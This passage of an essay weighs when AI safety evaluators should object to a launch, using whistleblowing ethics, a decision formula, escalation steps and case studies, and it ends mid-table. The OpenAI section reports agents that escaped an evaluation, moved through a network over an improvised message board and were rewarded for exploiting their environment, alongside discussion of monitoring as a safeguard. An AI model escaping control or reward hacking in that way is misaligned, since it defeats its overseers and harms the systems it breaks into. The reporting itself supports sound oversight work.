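Philosophers have written more about going public than about objecting inside a company. They usually start from De George's five conditions, which Lee reproduces in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. If the first three are met, an employee is morally permitted to go public about a dangerous product, and if all five are met, the employee has a duty to.

| De George's condition | Needed for | Ruth's position before she speaks |
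|---|---|---|
| The product will do serious and considerable harm | Permission | Uncertain, because seven tests never ran |
| She has told her superiors | Permission | Not yet |
| She has exhausted the internal channels, including the board | Permission | Not yet |
| She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer | Duty | She can prove that testing was thin, but not that the model is dangerous |
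| Strong evidence shows that publicity will prevent the harm | Duty | None |

Ruth is far from having a duty, or even permission, to go public. But De George's conditions make internal objection more important, because she can't meet the second and third without it. They also require less evidence from someone who only wants to speak to her manager. This is reasonable because a company can respond to a weak but worrying result by running more tests, which a newspaper reader can't do. A mistaken objection also usually does less harm if it stays inside the company. Course material from TU Delft warns that unjustified whistleblowing can harm the organisation.

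The condition that objectors have documentary evidence is awkward when safety staff lack the resources to do their work, because their objection is that the evidence is missing. Boisjoly could not have met this condition without his cold-weather data. But if the company has the burden of proving that a deployment is safe, a list of seven tests that were never run might be enough to satisfy the condition.

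In *Repercussions and responsibility*, Kenyon criticises the assumption that staff can safely use internal channels. Managers may suppress a reported problem before anyone fixes it, and still punish the employee for reporting it. Long-serving employees with high standing face less of this risk. This criticism weakens the case for requiring everyone to exhaust internal channels before going outside the company.

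Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory does not fit what people know about actual whistleblowers. Davis thinks the duty to blow the whistle comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*). He tested this view on Boisjoly's testimony to the presidential commission. Boisjoly testified after the accident, when he could no longer save the crew, although a defender of De George could answer that he might have protected the next crew.

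Kenyon paraphrases his conditions as follows. The employee belongs to the organisation voluntarily and knows about the problem through that involvement. She believes that the organisation is acting wrongly, that her involvement contributes to the wrongdoing, and that the problem will probably continue unless she reports it. All three beliefs must be justified, and the first two must also be true.

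The two theories can lead to different decisions about whether to sign. Suppose Ruth is certain that her manager will ignore her. She has little reason to object if her duty depends on preventing harm, but she still has a strong reason not to sign if it depends on avoiding complicity, because her signature would be her contribution to the launch.

But complicity requires wrongdoing, and a risky decision isn't always wrongdoing. An executive who reads Ruth's five results, describes them honestly and launches anyway may simply be mistaken. A launch document that lists twelve completed tests when Ruth has only five results is a lie. Under Davis's theory, Ruth therefore has a much stronger duty to refuse a false statement than to resist an honest decision she dislikes.

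In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent may deserve praise but is not a duty, and that it becomes a duty when it is part of an organisation's practices of accountability. Their *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019) describes this second kind of reporting as an ordinary way for an organisation to correct itself. That description fits internal objections well. If a company asks safety staff for their judgement before a release, they need no special moral theory to explain why they should answer honestly.

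### When one person can act alone

Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction often pays too much, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) found the same problem among people who want to do good. When any one of them can act alone, the person with the most extreme estimate decides for everyone.

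Suppose ten well-meaning evaluators with ordinary judgment could each leak a set of test logs, and leaking would do more harm than good. Each judges independently and has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the leak would help. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰, or about 82%. With four evaluators, it is about 50%.

A veto creates the same problem in reverse. If ten people must all approve a launch, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good model, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 82%. Colleagues who rely on the same test results tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower in both cases.

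Internal advice is different because Ruth's objection does not settle anything by itself. The chair of the advisory group can compare it with the other nine evaluators' views. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing data and reasoning as a first defence against the curse, and also discuss majority votes, which limit the influence of extreme opinions. Both remedies fail if people keep their doubts to themselves.

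"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for someone who disagrees with her group. Ruth could keep saying that the launch is a mistake without trying to stop it on her own. The paper also calculates how cautious people should be about acting alone. Under one set of assumptions, if two people can act, each should do so only when the benefit appears greater than about half the typical error in their estimates. With four people, the benefit should appear greater than the full typical error.

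Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is an obvious counterexample. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a fair vote might have included outsiders. But they concede that conformity makes matters worse in a group whose members are already too reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their admission that history does not clearly support their principle. If fear or a sense of futility already keeps most safety staff quiet, the curse is a poor reason to ask them for more restraint.

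The unilateralist's curse can affect AI developers too. If several companies could release a dangerous model, the most optimistic one is likely to go first. This supports the fear of careless rivals, but it also gives a company reason to doubt its own optimism when it is the only one ready to launch.

### A decision rule

A simple formula can help staff decide whether an objection is worth making. Let *p* be the probability of harm if the launch goes ahead, *L* the size of that harm and *D* the cost of delay. Let *r* be the chance that the objection succeeds, and *K* its cost to the objector. The rule is to object when

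*r*(*pL* − *D*) > *K*

If the objection succeeds, the company avoids an expected harm of *pL* but loses *D* from the delay. The objector loses *K* whether or not she succeeds.

Suppose Ruth thinks the launch has a 2% chance of causing $500m of harm, so the expected harm is $10m. A delay would cost $5m, for a net benefit of $5m. Objecting would cost her $0.2m in lost pay and prospects.

| Chance that the objection succeeds | Expected benefit | Cost to Ruth | What the rule favours |
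|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5m | $0.2m | Objecting |
| 4% | $0.2m | $0.2m | Neither |
| 2% | $0.1m | $0.2m | Silence |

The case for the delay is equally strong in every row. Ruth stays silent in the last row only because she doubts anyone will listen. A company that routinely ignores objections will therefore hear fewer of them, and its executives may mistake the silence for agreement.

Ruth can improve her chances by asking for a change that costs the company less. If the company could launch on Friday with the model unable to change security settings, the cost might fall from $5m to $1m. With a 5% chance of success, the expected benefit of asking would be $0.45m, more than twice the cost to her.

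The formula applies only if a successful objection removes the danger, but a delay may achieve much less. If two more weeks would reduce the probability of harm only from 2% to 1.5%, the company would spend $5m to avoid $2.5m of expected harm. Ruth should object only if she can name a test or safeguard that would reduce expected harm by more than the delay would cost.

Staff can also include the race argument in the formula. Suppose a delay has a 10% chance of leading a rival to launch a model it would otherwise have held back, and that this model has a 4% chance of causing the same $500m of harm. This adds $2m to the cost of delay, but the delay is still worth $3m on balance. Delay is the worse choice only if its chance of triggering the rival's launch exceeds 25%. An executive who relies on the race argument should be able to explain why the chance is above 25%.

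### Whether the objector's costs should count

If everyone's losses count equally, the calculation should include Ruth's $0.2m loss. In the last row of the table, her loss would exceed the public's expected gain. But some unpleasantness is part of an evaluator's job, as heat is part of a firefighter's, so she shouldn't stay silent to avoid an awkward meeting.

The risk of losing her career may affect whether a safety employee is obliged to object. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) lists demotion, bullying, dismissal and even imprisonment among the risks whistleblowers face, and raises the question of whether such risks defeat the obligation to blow the whistle. The version of De George's theory that Kenyon paraphrases requires an employee to accept only a reasonable risk to her own wellbeing.

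Kenyon would go further and make the duty stronger for people with more privilege, who can usually expect lighter punishment. In Ruth's case, with a 10% chance of success, under the rule a director who risks $50,000 should object and a junior colleague who risks $1m should stay silent. Rank is an imperfect guide to risk, however, because a senior employee may have much more unvested stock to lose.

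Letting the company set *K* is also somewhat perverse, because it could make silence the recommended choice by punishing objectors more harshly, without making its models any safer. It seems better to treat the personal harm Ruth would face for objecting as a possible excuse for her silence, and to leave it out when judging whether the company should have delayed. It excuses less if she also signs a statement she knows to be false. Legal protection would help by reducing that harm.

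*K* may also include the loss of influence that worries Shlegeris. If objecting would lose Ruth's team its only chance to install a monitor, the public would bear some of that loss, and Ruth should count that part in full. She should be honest with herself about whether that part or the rest of *K* is keeping her quiet.

### Irreversible harm

A company can judge launches by their average cost when it can repair the damage and carry on. If it makes 50 launches, each with a 2% risk of a $500m loss, it can expect about one such loss and compare that with the $250m it would have spent on 50 delays. This comparison doesn't work if the harm is a large number of deaths, or a model that copies itself beyond anyone's control. At the same 2% risk, the chance of at least one such disaster in 50 launches is about 64%, and there may be no later launches to make up for it.

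The rule also leaves out what the company could learn by waiting. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw would give a launch a 10% chance of causing $500m of harm. The expected harm is $2.5m, so a $5m delay looks wasteful. But a one-day test that costs $0.5m and reliably finds the flaw would be worth running, because the company would then pay for the full delay only if the flaw were there, which brings the expected cost to $0.75m. When harm is reversible, a company can sometimes learn the same thing by launching to a few customers and withdrawing the model if it misbehaves, but when harm is irreversible, it has to find out before launching.

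For the largest harms, the formula depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $10m, the same as in Ruth's original case. If the chance is one in a million, the expected cost is $1m and a $5m delay no longer seems worthwhile. It would take about 300,000 independent test runs without a failure to tell these probabilities apart, so someone who wants to launch can choose the lower one.

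A limit agreed in advance, such as the 1% chance of escape in Shlegeris's cautious standard, is harder to adjust in this way, though it leaves out the downsides of a delay. With such a limit, Ruth would no longer have to guess the probability of a disaster before objecting. She could object because the company had not shown that the risk was below its own limit.

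## Ways of objecting and how an objection is escalated

Safety staff who decide to object can do anything from asking a question in a launch meeting to writing to a regulator. The later steps are usually harder for them to take and leave a record that is more difficult to ignore. They should normally take the easiest step that could still change the decision.

| Step | What it costs her | Record it leaves | When to go further |
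|---|---|---|---|
| Question in a meeting | A moment's awkwardness | Often none | The answer doesn't deal with the risk |
| Written objection | An hour's work and some irritation | A dated text in her own words | Nobody replies, or the reply ignores the evidence |
| Request for named resources | More work, and a result she must accept | What she asked for and what she got | Her manager can't or won't provide them |
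| Conditional sign-off (approval that holds only if the company meets stated conditions) | Her name is on the release | The conditions and who must meet them | Someone drops a condition |
| Refusal to sign | Open conflict with her manager | A missing signature, and her reasons if she writes them down | The launch goes ahead on the unsupported claim |
| Appeal to the advisory group | Her manager's trust | The group's recommendation | Leadership rejects the recommendation without answering it |
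| Appeal to the board | The trust of the executives | Board papers, if the objection reaches them | The board doesn't act and the danger is serious, or the company may be breaking the law |
| Report to a regulator | Possibly her job, and legal fees | A file the company doesn't control | The regulator has no power over the problem |

Ruth doesn't always have to follow this order. If a model has already reached the internet, she should call whoever can shut it down and do the paperwork later. She can also bypass a manager who wrote the false claim she is objecting to.

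Losing the argument is not in itself a reason for a safety employee to escalate her objection. If her manager corrects the launch document and blocks the model from changing security settings, for example, the advisory group would have nothing to decide on appeal.

### Speaking up in a meeting

People in meetings can easily brush a question aside, and the person who asked it may not know how hard to press. Airlines faced this problem in the cockpit, where a junior pilot might mention a danger without getting the captain to act. They introduced crew resource management, which trains crews to use everyone's knowledge. It includes graded assertiveness, a way of objecting more firmly each time the other person fails to respond.

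The best-known version is PACE, which stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Psych Safety's *PACE Assertiveness* describes it as a way to speak up to people with more power without becoming aggressive. Hospitals teach it too. In an example from RCEMLearning's *Communication PACE*, a nurse sees a patient's oxygen level fall to 85% during an endoscopy. She probes by asking whether the doctor is happy with that level. When he sees no problem, she alerts him that it is falling and should be higher. He says he has nearly finished. She challenges him by telling him to stop, because the patient is unwell and the level is down to 80%. At the emergency step, she would say what must happen immediately.

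Starting gently gives the other person a chance to change course without losing face. According to The Nautical Institute's *PACE Model*, grading the response reduces the risk of confrontation, and a crew may not need all four of its steps. Sydney HEMS (2017), an Australian air ambulance service, teaches a version in which staff state facts the other person can't dispute, then offer a solution and ask for agreement. *Graded Assertiveness Training Models*, a thread on a pilots' forum, mentions a shorter formula: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable", "this is a safety issue".

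Ruth might first ask what would stop the model if the monitoring missed an attempt to switch off security settings. If her manager says the monitoring is good enough, she can point out that it failed one of five tests and that seven others never ran. If he still wants to move on, she can say that the launch document contains a claim the team can't support and that she won't sign it. She should save emergency language for immediate danger, such as a model breaking out of its sandbox during the meeting.

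It is harder to show that this training works. After a 2009 crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the first officer had not pressed the captain on his decision to continue an approach while they struggled with a flap problem. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the board recommended role-playing or simulator exercises to teach first officers to voice concerns assertively. Crew resource management training was already compulsory, so the NTSB evidently thought it did too little for junior pilots. That doesn't show that more exercises would have prevented the crash. An instructor can see whether a pilot speaks up in a simulator, but airline crashes are so rare that it is difficult to measure whether the training prevents them.

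The NTSB also wanted airlines to teach captains to lead in a way that encourages first officers to speak up. AI companies could teach the same to the managers who run launch meetings, since Ruth's wording matters little if her manager has already decided not to listen.

Speaking up also works less well before a launch than during a flight, where the captain and first officer face the same danger and may have only minutes to act. Ruth's manager can say "good point", move to the next item and launch the model three days later. Ruth should use that time to write her objection down.

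### What to put in writing

A usable written objection starts with the claim in doubt. A reader can check "we can't say that monitoring catches every attempt," but is likely to answer "I'm worried about monitoring" with reassurance. The objection then lists the missing evidence and how much time or computing power the team needs to get it. If no amount of testing would settle the question, the writer should say so and ask for a different claim or a stronger safeguard.

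The writer next proposes a reduced release that could go ahead in the meantime. To do this, she has to say which part of the launch is dangerous, and her proposal gives the decision-maker an alternative to overruling her. The reduced release needs its own evidence, because an untested restriction may be no safer than the original plan.

Staff should address an objection to a named person who can change the date or scope, and ask for a reply by a deadline that leaves time to act on it. If the objection goes to a mailing list, each reader can assume somebody else will answer. Staff should also say what they will do if the deadline passes without a reply, so that their manager has been warned and can't reasonably treat an appeal as an ambush.

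It also helps to cite the company's own rules. An OpenAI employee who objects to a training run, for instance, can quote the company's call for structured safety documentation. She is then asking the company to meet a standard it chose, which is harder to dismiss as one employee's excessive caution.

### A memo for a four-week evaluation

Suppose Ruth's next project is a coding agent that works inside customers' files. The company allows at most one unauthorised deletion or overwrite per 1,000 tasks. Her team planned four weeks of tests, but leadership has given it one week. She writes to Tom Harris, the head of product, who sets the launch date.

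> To: Tom Harris
> From: Ruth, evaluation team
> Monday 2 March
>
> The launch document for 9 March says the agent deletes or overwrites files without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. We can't support that claim by then. We have time for 750 test runs, and even if all of them are clean, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 250. We need about 3,000 clean runs, which would take four weeks, or two weeks with twice as many machines and a second reviewer. You could still launch on 9 March if the agent has to get the user's approval before it deletes or overwrites anything. That restriction passed its tests last month. Please let me know by noon on Wednesday whether you want to delay the launch or restrict the agent. If you would rather launch the full version on 9 March, the document needs to give the 1 in 250 figure, and someone with the authority to waive our limit needs to accept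 the risk. If I haven't heard from you by noon on Wednesday, I'll ask the advisory group to decide.

If Harris accepts, he gives the team a second week, the machines and the reviewer, and agrees to wait for the result. Ruth agrees to be bound by it. If all 3,000 runs are clean, she signs. If one fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 630, which is still above the limit, so she can't sign for the full version even though Harris gave her everything she asked for.

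Harris might instead keep the date and the present machines but agree to the restriction, and Ruth would then give a conditional sign-off. Her condition should protect customers from the start, for example "The agent must get approval until 3,000 runs are clean." If she wrote "We will restrict the agent if later tests go badly," customers would be exposed while the team works, and the company would find it harder to take the feature away from paying customers than to withhold it at launch.

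Two weeks after the launch, customers are complaining about the constant requests for approval. The team has finished 2,250 runs, all clean, and the product team wants to remove the restriction. The upper bound is now about 1 in 750, close to the limit but still above it. Ruth signed off only on the restricted agent, so the full version needs a new sign-off. Without that written limit on her approval, the product team could treat her original signature as covering both.

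If Harris refuses, Ruth's next step depends on what he does with the claim. If he changes the figure in the document to 1 in 250 and asks the advisory group to waive the limit, she can confirm that the evidence is described correctly without endorsing the launch. If he replies that 750 runs will have to do and leaves the false figure in place, she refuses to sign, writes her reason in the launch document and sends the chair of the advisory group her memo with his reply attached. If he doesn't answer by Wednesday noon, she does the same that afternoon, while the group still has time to meet before Monday.

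### Appealing above the decision-maker

Ruth should tell Harris about the appeal and send the chair the original memo, even if she now wishes she had written it more forcefully. If she sent a new version with extra complaints, Harris could fairly say he never had a chance to answer them. The chair needs to know that Ruth wants the group to decide whether the company may launch with a 1 in 250 bound when its limit is 1 in 1,000.

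An advisory group may not learn of a problem unless somebody raises it. It isn't clear whether OpenAI sends every model to its Safety Advisory Group, so an employee may have to ask for a review. The group's members can assess technical evidence, but they can only advise.

The board has authority over the executives, but its members are less familiar with the tests and may meet too rarely to stop a launch next Monday. Appealing to it makes most sense when executives have waived the company's own limit without explanation, or when the objection is about the executives themselves. Ruth should write for someone who has never read a test log, and ask for something the board can order, such as a delay until the advisory group has answered.

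Reaching the board does not guarantee action. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* cites five unnamed sources who say OpenAI staff warned management and the board about weak internal security even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of them came to believe that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about protecting the technology. One worry was that employees with source code access could see technical details of projects they didn't work on. OpenAI replied that it kept its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which attributes the report to Reuters, one source said that about a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems moved to security work in August 2026. That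 was more than three years after the earliest warnings and a month after the Hugging Face breach.

Former employees can appeal to the same bodies, but with less influence and no access to new evidence. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other researchers in October 2026, the three wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, warning that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

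A report to a regulator must concern something the regulator can act on. A consumer protection agency may have no rule about how many tests a coding agent needs, but it can investigate a company that tells customers "fewer than 1 in 1,000" when its own evaluators could only show fewer than 1 in 250. If the company publishes the correct figure and launches anyway, Ruth may still think the decision reckless, but she has much less to report. Whistleblower law affects what she can safely disclose and to whom, so she should get legal advice before sending documents.

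### The monitoring e-mails at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees warned executives in writing about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. They were told that testing had to move fast to meet the release date. The New York Times saw the messages, so the exchange itself is better supported than most anonymous accounts of the company.

Other parts of the story rest on the word of the employees, who told the Times that no extra security measures followed and that staff had raised similar concerns for months. According to the version published by DT Next, employees also asked about vulnerabilities in software the company used to manage day-to-day safety, and said that managers dismissed their questions or acted too slowly. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, which gives readers a reason to look closely at its framing. For example, the story's opening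 says that executives "ignored" the employees, although the executives did reply.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety and continued to develop its security practices, but recognized "a need to move faster". He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He did not give the executives' side of the exchange, including whether they had weighed the monitoring problem against the release date or had other safeguards in mind.

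OpenAI's own findings give some support to the view that the breach would not have happened if the executives had listened. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged its internal tests lacked the powerful safeguards it normally gives released models. OpenAI thought those safeguards, which include monitoring a model's written reasoning, would probably have flagged the agents' behaviour and let staff intervene sooner. This is close to what the two employees had worried about.

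But staff also failed to act on a warning they did receive. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. More monitoring would have produced more alerts but might not have changed that decision. OpenAI also found that one training run had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. Monitoring might have revealed this behavior, but someone would still have had to change the training.

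The Times does not say which tests the e-mails concerned or what monitoring the employees wanted, so outsiders can't tell whether the proposed measures would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The e-mails do show that executives were warned about the type of weakness that later mattered, which is a serious criticism even if acting on the warning would not have prevented the breach.

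A court may establish more. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI can contest these allegations. Pusateri replied in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab".

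The case also shows why an objection needs the right recipient. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Patrick Wardle, an outside researcher, had a similar difficulty in September, when his report of a flaw that could expose private ChatGPT logs stalled in the company's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly. An official channel should also work for people without such contacts.

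### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in November 2023. The tool was already public, so he was asking Microsoft to withdraw a product, which is harder than delaying one. According to Jones's complaint, as reported by O'Brien (2024) in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexually objectified image of a woman.

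According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Jones first reported his findings inside Microsoft, to its Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the product. Microsoft advised him to report them to OpenAI, which made the underlying model, DALL-E 3, and he did. He also urged Microsoft to remove the tool from public use until it had better safeguards, but the company refused.

That winter, Jones published an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. O'Brien dates the post to December, while Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* dates it to January. Jones says a manager told him that Microsoft's legal team had demanded he delete the post, which he "reluctantly did". He took his concerns to US senators and to the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft is based, and met Senate staff in February.

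On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He had gone public before appealing to the board, which De George's conditions would not have allowed. A defender could answer that Jones had already tried the responsible office, the product's executives and the supplier.

His complaint suited the FTC because it concerned what Microsoft told consumers as well as what the tool could do. ABC 17 News' *Microsoft employee* reports that he criticised the company for marketing the tool as safe, including for children, despite known risks. Because Microsoft had refused to withdraw the tool, he was also asking for a smaller change, a consumer warning on the product, according to Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. His evidence was easy to check, and CNBC successfully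 repeated his tests. An evaluator who thinks an unreleased model might deceive its monitors usually can't give a journalist or regulator evidence that is so easy to check.

Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's efforts to test its technology and make it safer, and that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to investigate and address the problems. Jones agreed that the "core issue" lay with DALL-E, which OpenAI made, but said that ChatGPT used the same model with additional safeguards that already addressed many of the problems. If he was right, Microsoft could have made its own product safer without waiting for OpenAI to change the model.

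The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter and declined to comment further. The letter was a record that Microsoft's lawyers couldn't ask him to delete, but the FTC would decide whether to act on it.

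## Why staff defer or stay silent

Shane Jones kept objecting after Microsoft refused to withdraw its image generator, but many employees who notice a problem never mention it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up at work, and nearly a quarter said they definitely were not.

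The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university, and anyone who had held back even once would count among the 34, however often they had spoken up. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how many concerns an AI company is missing. It is more useful for understanding which subjects people avoid and why. The most common subject was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), and an objection to a launch often implies that kind of criticism. If Ruth writes that the monitoring failed, for example, her objection also reflects on whoever built it.

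### How to tell the reasons apart

Suppose Ruth knows about a failed test and says nothing in the launch meeting. Her manager sees only that nobody objected, but he needs to know why, because a remedy that addresses one reason for silence may not address another. An anonymous reporting form helps if Ruth is afraid of him, but not if she thinks nobody reads the forms.

| Why Ruth says nothing | What would suggest that this is the reason |
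|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | She tells friends about the failed test, and would report it if nobody could trace the report to her |
| Expected futility | She wouldn't bother with an anonymous report either, but speaks up after a colleague's objection changes a launch |
| Deference to rank | She would have questioned the same plan if it had come from someone at her own level |
| Deference to apparent consensus | She objects if asked before the meeting, but not after nine colleagues have nodded |
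| Deference to favourable metrics | Her doubts faded when she saw the overall scores, though she can't explain how the scores answer them |
| Loyalty to colleagues or the mission | She tells the monitor's designer privately but keeps the fault out of the launch document, or says that a delay would only help a worse company |
| Money tied to the company's success | She becomes more critical after selling her shares, and a promise of anonymity makes no difference |

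These signs are rough, and people often have several reasons at once, as most of the MBA students did. People may also misjudge their own motives, because it is easier to tell themselves that a vice-president must know best than to admit they are afraid of him.

### Fear of a bad name, and the feeling that nothing will change

The students worried less about dismissal than about what their colleagues would think. Milliken and colleagues found that 30% feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% feared damaging a relationship they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference. Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, came fourth at 22.5%. A promise never to dismiss objectors would therefore not address much of this worry.

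Once colleagues think of someone as a troublemaker, they may hear her ordinary questions as attacks and leave her out of discussions. With less information and help, she does worse work, which seems to confirm their opinion of her. Evaluators are especially vulnerable to this because they depend on engineers for access to models, logs and computing time.

In *Organizational silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken gave that name to the widespread withholding of information about possible problems. They treat it as a property of the whole organisation rather than the result of one employee's timidity. Their summary, *Sounds of Silence*, traces it to managers who fear criticism and find it less credible when it comes from subordinates. Such managers may also believe that employees are self-interested, that senior people know best and that disagreement is a bad sign. They ask for few opinions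 and react badly to the ones they get, so employees conclude that their opinions are unwelcome.

Employees can also overestimate the danger of speaking up. If someone criticises a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events even when they are unrelated. A manager who has never punished anyone can therefore end up with a silent team and, as Morrison and Milliken warn, mistake the silence for consensus.

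Their theory only partly fits AI companies. They expect silence in fiercely competitive industries where resources are shrinking, but leading AI companies have been growing fast. They also expect shared beliefs about speaking up to form more easily where staff stay for a long time, but safety posts at OpenAI change hands often. The theory fits better where they say that people who depend on each other's work compare experiences more, because evaluators and engineers depend on each other in this way.

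The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 Max says that Boeing employees at several levels knew that a cockpit alert meant to show when sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Some began the process of telling customers, but the information never left the company. Boeing said its senior leaders had not known. Neither Boeing nor its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), considers the alert critical to safety, so the case is better evidence of poor communication than of danger.

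The same report describes how a warning can reach a company's leaders and still seem futile. In mid-2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, raised concerns about the pace of production and recommended a temporary halt, but Boeing kept the same production rate. In February 2019, after he had retired and the first of the two Max crashes had occurred, Pierson wrote to the board. He says no member ever replied. Boeing's chief executive testified that the company had looked into Pierson's concerns and added quality checks. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. But an employee who had watched this happen could reasonably have decided not to write to the board.

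### Rules that nobody has written down

Some people hold back without having seen anyone punished or ignored. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. In the first of their four studies, interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs kept employees from sharing even ideas meant to help the company.

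*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's blog summary of the paper, lists five beliefs that discourage employees from speaking up: that a boss will take criticism of a project personally, that you need solid data or a solution before you speak, that you shouldn't go over your boss's head, that you shouldn't embarrass your boss, and that speaking up will harm your career.

The belief that an objection needs solid data is the most damaging for staff who lack the resources to do their job. An evaluator who has run five of twelve tests may believe she has to stay quiet until she has run the rest, when she should be reporting that they are missing. The belief that she shouldn't go over her boss's head would also stop her from escalating. A company can write an appeals procedure without changing either belief, because neither was adopted as policy.

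Amy Edmondson studied psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. Because the belief is specific to a team, an employee might object freely in one team and keep quiet in another nearby. Psychological safety doesn't require people to be gentle with each other's ideas, and it doesn't make their objections effective. A team can argue openly every week while its vice-president launches on schedule, and after a while some members will stop arguing because it is pointless.

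Psychological safety is also hard to judge by counting complaints, because a team that reports no problems may have none or may have learned not to mention them. If something goes wrong after a launch, managers can check by comparing what staff knew beforehand with what they raised.

### What a leader's manner can change

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (Barzallo Salazar et al., 2014) gives some of the clearest evidence that leaders affect whether people speak up. The researchers trained 55 medical students on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The researchers had randomly assigned 28 students to a surgeon who said things like "Your opinion is important" and 27 to one who said things like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told the student to cut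 without burning first.

In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. The surgeon's manner is the best explanation for the difference, because students were assigned at random, the operation was otherwise the same, and the groups did not differ significantly in personality or level of training.

The students had just learned the rule that the surgeon broke, so they could recognise the mistake at once. Ruth has to tell her manager that a claim about an unfamiliar system lacks support, and it is harder for her to be sure she is right. She is also an experienced professional with days to think, whereas the students had seconds. The 52-point gap therefore doesn't reliably predict what would happen in a launch meeting. It still suggests that a manager who opens with "we're launching on Friday,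 so let's keep this short" may not hear objections that staff would have raised if he had asked for them.

Training the junior person may achieve less. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) used a randomised simulation to test a workshop on speaking up, and the workshop did not have the intended effect. The two experiments involved different people and tasks, so they don't prove that training bosses works better.

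### Deference to rank

Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested how nurses respond to an order they have good grounds to refuse. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug whose label set a daily maximum of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived. Hospital rules did not allow telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. All but one of the nurses went to give the pills, which were placebos, and a hidden observer stopped them.

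Later studies changed the conditions. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses using the name of a real doctor, asked them to give an overdose of Valium, a drug they knew well, and left them free to consult colleagues. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues had an actor playing a senior physician give an incorrect drug order to teams resuscitating a simulated child. In 2022 Violato and colleagues observed whether students would challenge an actor playing a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin.

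| Situation | Went along with the senior person, or failed to challenge directly |
|---|---|
| Unknown doctor, unfamiliar drug, by telephone (1966) | 21 of 22 nurses (95%) |
| Known doctor, familiar drug, colleagues to consult (1977) | 2 of 18 nurses (11%) |
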